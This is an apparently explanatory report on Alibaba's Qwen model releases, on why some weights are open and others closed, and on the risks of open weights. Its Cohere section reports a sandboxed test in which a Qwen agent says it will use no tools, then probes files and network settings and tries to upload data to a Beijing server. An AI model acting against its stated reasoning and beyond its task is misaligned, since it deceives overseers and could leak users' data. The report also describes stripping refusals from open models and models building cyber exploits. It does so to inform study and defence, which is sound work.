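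According to the newspaper's sources, senior managers had been pressing Lin about how much computing and other resources went into training open models. The pressure grew after Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu released models around the lunar new year that were better than Qwen at coding. One person familiar with Alibaba's strategy complained that Lin's team cared too much about benchmark rankings and open source, "which doesn't provide value for the cloud business".

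That complaint contradicts what Tsai said in Dubai weeks before Lin left. It comes from an unnamed person who favoured the new leadership, so it may not describe Lin's work fairly. The comparison with rivals is a poor argument against openness, because Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu publish open models themselves. The complaint about money is harder to dismiss, because the cloud division could not easily show which customers had come because of Qwen.

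The same person said Alibaba would continue releasing advanced open models "in some areas". Alibaba declined to comment to the newspaper, so this was not a public commitment. The new leadership did not end open releases, and within five months of Lin's departure, Alibaba announced that it would open a Max model for the first time.

### Why Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max

A week after Alibaba released the Qwen3.8-Max weights, Wu told analysts that the company releases open models because they increase demand for its cloud. But this was equally true in May, when Alibaba kept Qwen3.7-Max closed, so it does not explain the timing of the release.

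Competition from Moonshot may explain why Alibaba gives some models away and sells others. Moonshot released Kimi K3 with open weights in July 2026, and its 2.8 trillion parameters made it the world's largest open model, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*. Hugging Face's report, which the article summarises, found that in each month from January to July, the largest open Chinese model released had at least 754 billion parameters. Qwen was the most popular open model family, but Alibaba's largest open model in that period had 397 billion parameters.

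Alibaba announced the open release of Qwen3.8-Max only weeks after K3 appeared. Once customers could download K3, it would have been harder for Alibaba to charge for Qwen3.8-Max as a closed model. Opening it also gave Alibaba a chance to win back developers who wanted the strongest model they could run or adapt themselves.

All of this is inference. Alibaba has not described the release as a response to K3, and the timing could be a coincidence. The licence probably also made the decision easier. It requires larger hosting businesses to obtain a separate licence, which prevents much of the revenue loss that had made opening a Max model expensive.

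### Why it kept Qwen4-Max closed

Alibaba does not appear to have explained why it keeps the weights of Qwen4-Max closed. Its launch post does not mention the weights, and 钛媒体's short news report on the launch, *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, gives no explanation either. In the comments on the September-quarter results quoted in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026), Wu discussed chips, cloud infrastructure, models and agents, but not open weights.

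Alibaba most likely keeps Qwen4-Max closed for the revenue. It had set itself a demanding year-end target for model services, and no other company can sell access to the model. According to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, Alibaba cut the API price at launch by 25 percent for input tokens and by 70 percent for input that the system has already processed and stored. Such cuts are easier to afford when no other host can undercut them with the same model.

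Alibaba may also have wanted to protect the design of Qwen4-Max, which was new, whereas Qwen3.8-Max was an enlarged version of an older one. This seems less convincing, because the company described the main changes publicly and released a small Qwen4 model less than three weeks later. Safety is another possible reason. Stan reports that Alibaba removed training data that could make the model better at cyberattacks, but does not say that it withheld the weights for safety.

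Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed in November even though competition from Moonshot was still strong, so that competition cannot fully explain which models Alibaba opens. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Alibaba already had a 2.4-trillion-parameter model available for download, so it could keep Qwen4-Max, the cheaper and more efficient successor, for paying customers without leaving the market for large open models.

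## The dispute over the risks of releasing Qwen's weights

Critics of Qwen's open releases mainly worry that criminals will misuse the models, that the models will leak data from the companies running them, that they carry Chinese censorship abroad, and that foreign businesses will come to depend on them. Keeping the weights private helps mainly with misuse. It tends to make the other three problems worse, because customers of a closed model have to send their data to Alibaba, cannot retrain the model, and lose access if Alibaba withdraws it.

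### Misuse

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help writing malware. A developer that hosts its own model can also watch for suspicious use, block customers and fix a weakness for everyone at once. It can do none of these things with a copy that someone else has downloaded and runs themselves. Anyone who has the weights can also train the refusals away, and Alibaba cannot recall copies that people already have.

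The Hugging Face model page *Qwen3.8 27B absolute heresy* offers a version of Qwen3.8-27B that someone altered to refuse less. This shows that refusals are a weak barrier, but not that the altered model can do serious harm. The danger of a model that answers every question about weapons depends on what it knows, so testing its capabilities matters more than testing whether it refuses.

Some of the most worrying recent evidence concerns another Chinese developer, Zhipu. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites an American AI company's finding from September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits (working attacks on software flaws) by itself. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model deemed too dangerous for general release five months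 earlier. The committees add that removing such a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

According to the same report, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. If NIST's comparison included Qwen3.8-Max, which came out in August, Qwen was weaker at cyberattacks, but the ranking does not show by how much. The committees also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These cases make misuse of open weights a practical concern, but they do not measure the risk from Qwen itself.

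Defenders of open releases reply that a release should be judged by the risk it adds beyond that of models already available. Kimi K3, which is larger than Qwen3.8-Max, could be downloaded before Alibaba released its Max weights. A criminal who could not get Qwen could have used K3 instead, so on this view Alibaba's release added little risk.

This is a good argument about any single release, but every developer can make it about its rivals' models, so the releases together may add a lot of risk even if each adds only a little. The argument is also weaker for models that have no close substitute, and a small model may be one of them. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* calls Qwen3.8-27B "easily" the most capable model that runs on a consumer machine. Someone can run it at home, where no hosting company will notice what they ask. Running the 2.4-trillion-parameter Max model takes a group of expensive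 servers, and renting them leaves records. The 27-billion-parameter model may therefore have added more risk from ordinary criminals than the Max model did, even though it is less capable.

The best way to test how much risk Qwen's release added would be to give one group of people an altered Qwen model, a similar group a rival open model and a third only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in for an attack. A high score for the Qwen group would not show the added risk without the other groups' scores.

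### What Cohere's test found

The Canadian AI company Cohere reported on 26 October 2026 that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one of Alibaba's open-weight models, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing. Alibaba had released the model in August as a preview of the Qwen4 design. According to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), it came under a custom licence and had more than three million downloads on Hugging Face by the time of Cohere's report.

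Cohere was running the model as an agent, meaning software carried out the commands it wrote. The task came from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that tests agents on the work of a security analyst. The model had to write a rule for detecting malware that someone downloads with curl, a common file-transfer tool, and then runs.

The model's written reasoning said that it would not use any tools. It then did the following, according to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*:

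1. It listed the files in a temporary folder.
2. It checked which file-transfer tools the machine had.
3. It read the machine's network settings.
4. It tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket in Beijing, and checked whether the upload had worked.

Cohere ran all this in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection, so nothing got out. Franzen (2026) points out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the upload command contained only the test string, not the file list or the network settings. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule.

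Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls. That is rare for a single user, but up to 100 such attempts could occur each week on a service that handles 10 million agent actions a week.

Cohere then looked for the trigger by writing the start of a command and letting the model finish it, hundreds of times. In 23 to 36 percent of these completions, the model wrote an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent. These figures are much less informative than the first one because Cohere had already begun the command for the model. The method reveals which addresses the model has learned to produce, but not how often it would contact them unprompted.

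There are three main explanations for the original attempt:

- **Alibaba planted it.** The destination and the mismatch with the model's stated reasoning make people suspect this. But when VentureBeat, the site that published Franzen's article, contacted the storage address after Cohere's announcement, the server replied that the bucket did not exist. It may have existed earlier, but a spy would need one that worked.
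- **The model was testing its rule.** Several security specialists said that an analyst might well imitate an attack to see what traces it leaves. This fits the task only partly, because the rule was about downloads and the model attempted an upload.
- **It was a leftover from training.** Developers train agents in thousands of simulated work environments and reward them for finishing tasks. If Alibaba's environments regularly saved files to its own cloud, the model could have learned to do so by default, as Сизов (2026), in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, explains.

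The third explanation is the most likely. It accounts for both the harmless content and the Alibaba address, and Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang said the company's own models had picked up strange habits in training simulators. Cohere says it cannot tell whether the behaviour was deliberate.

Cohere published its raw records and a script for repeating the test. One early sceptic who reviewed the records found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). Cohere did not publish the same test for Llama, DeepSeek, Kimi or its own models, so its results don't show whether Qwen is unusual. Cohere also competes with Qwen for business and government customers, so it gains if they become warier of Chinese models.

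Alibaba had not publicly responded to the finding by 27 October. It did not answer questions from VentureBeat or The Register, and Reuters could not reach it outside business hours, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). It would help a lot if Alibaba explained how it built the training environments, because only Alibaba can check whether they used that storage address.

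### When running Qwen locally protects data

Running an open-weight model on a company's own servers keeps its data in-house in only some set-ups. Many companies choose open weights because they believe it always does, an idea that Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes as "our data can't leave the building".

The weights are a file of numbers and cannot send data anywhere by themselves. A model produces text, and the software around it determines what happens to that text. Larch, the invented start-up that sorts customer emails, needs only a label such as "refund" or "complaint" from Qwen. If the model wrote a command to upload a file instead, Larch's software would reject it as an invalid label. But if Larch turned the model into an agent that could run commands and reach the internet, the same command could send customers' emails to a stranger.

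| Set-up | Who receives the data in normal use | Could the model's commands send it elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's API | Alibaba | Only if the customer or Alibaba connects tools |
| Another company's hosting service | The hosting company | Only if the customer or host connects tools |
| Own servers, no tools | Nobody outside | No |
| Own servers, agent with internet access | Nobody outside | Yes |
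| Own servers, agent limited to approved addresses | Nobody outside | Only to those addresses |

The last set-up is a fairly easy precaution, and it would have stopped the upload that Cohere saw. It makes sense for agents built on any model, since an American model can also run a foolish command or follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Zhang recommends treating an open model like any other program downloaded from the internet.

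However, local hosting does not protect a company from bad output. If Qwen writes code with a security hole and the company installs it, the company's software has that hole regardless of where the model ran.

Governments have not fully settled how to treat this difference. In October the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. Cohere has asked governments to say whether their restrictions on Chinese AI also cover downloaded models that run on government computers.

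### Censorship

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Developers can comply partly by blocking certain questions or answers with filters, and partly by training the model to avoid or slant some topics. People who download a model avoid the filters on the developer's service but still get the effects of the training. A copy of Qwen run outside China may therefore still avoid questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

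Open weights make these effects easier to study. Researchers can put thousands of political questions to one fixed version of a model, in Chinese and in English, and others can repeat the test on the same version, whereas Alibaba can change a hosted model between tests. For generations such as Qwen2.5, Alibaba also published base models, which have not had the training that turns them into assistants. Comparing a base model with the finished one can help researchers find the stage of training at which a refusal appeared.

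Users can also change a model's behaviour. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on topics censored in China. The same freedom allows other people to remove a model's safety refusals, and Alibaba cannot release weights that prevent this while still allowing changes like Perplexity's.

Refusals are easier to deal with because anyone can see them. It is harder to find and correct an answer that sounds complete but leaves out a massacre, since developers first have to agree on what a fair answer would contain. Such omissions hardly affect a company that uses Qwen to answer questions about holiday bookings, but they are a serious problem for a history tutor or a tool that summarises the news.

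### Dependence on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees, published their joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They compare the spread of these models to that of equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairmen warn that removing Chinese models could also take years and cost taxpayers billions, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

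The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on the servers of US-based providers, and its Qwen-based assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The committees found that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one.

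The House Homeland Security Committee argues that the strategy is deliberate, citing a Chinese State Council directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees argue that state support lets Chinese developers run heavy losses while winning customers, and that the terms then tighten. They point to new licences that make some large users negotiate separate agreements, as the Qwen3.8-Max licence does, and to reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

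The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A telecoms network needs spare parts and updates from its supplier, whereas a downloaded model keeps working without Alibaba, and its Apache 2.0 license is permanent. If Alibaba stopped releasing models, Airbnb's assistant would continue to run on the ones it already uses.

Airbnb would be stuck with an ageing model, though, and to switch it would have to retrain a different model on its own data, test it and adjust the software around it. The committees say that replacing models can take months. That is a lot of work, but far less than rebuilding a phone network. Their argument that models are harder to trace than equipment is stronger. Someone can download Qwen, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product whose buyers never learn where the model came from.

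Dependence is a bigger danger with a closed model such as Qwen4-Max, because the supplier can raise its price or switch it off. Companies that build on Qwen4-35B-A3B, the small open-weight model released in December, mostly avoid that risk.

The case for open models rests on cost, competition and research. The committees themselves found that companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the same price and performance. A company that can download Qwen is also in a stronger position to negotiate prices with American providers.

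Open weights benefit outside researchers by letting them check developers' claims. The Next Web reported that Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 in July 2026 as second only to Claude Fable 5 but gave no test scores or model card. Once Alibaba released the weights, anyone with enough computing power could test the model. Cohere's investigation also depended on open weights because it needed full control over the model's environment.

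Many of the American critics object to who makes the models, not to open weights in general. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but they also want more American open models. A bill that Congress advanced in September would promote American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). This objection is separate from the argument about misuse, since a criminal can strip the refusals from an American open model just as well.

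### Whether closing Max reduces the risk

Alibaba announced new safety measures when it launched Qwen4-Max, but it apparently did not present them as a reason for withholding the weights. It kept training data for defensive security work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and removed data meant to improve the model's attack skills, Stan reports. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

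Closing the weights probably makes Qwen4-Max harder to misuse, whatever Alibaba's reason for doing it. Nobody outside the company can retrain the model, and Alibaba can block a customer who tries to build malware with it. But the weights of Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 are still available, so closing Qwen4-Max prevents only the harm that people could do with it but not with those models.

Removing data may be the more useful of Alibaba's two measures for open releases. Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, where further training can bring it out. If a model never learned a skill, an attacker needs suitable data and expertise to teach it. Alibaba could therefore reduce the risk of its open models by filtering their data in the same way. Filtering works less well against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, because an attacker also needs to find software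 flaws, and Alibaba deliberately kept the data that teaches this.

These describe what Alibaba did, but customers also need to know how well it worked. For an open model, useful evidence would include scores on dangerous tasks before and after testers tried to remove the refusals. Testing only the unaltered model provides little evidence of what people will do with the download.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, gave Alibaba Cloud a D− for its overall safety practices in the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the lowest grade among eight companies. The grade came almost a year before Qwen4-Max, so it does not reflect the new measures. The index grades companies rather than models, and a low grade can reflect limited disclosure as well as dangerous products.
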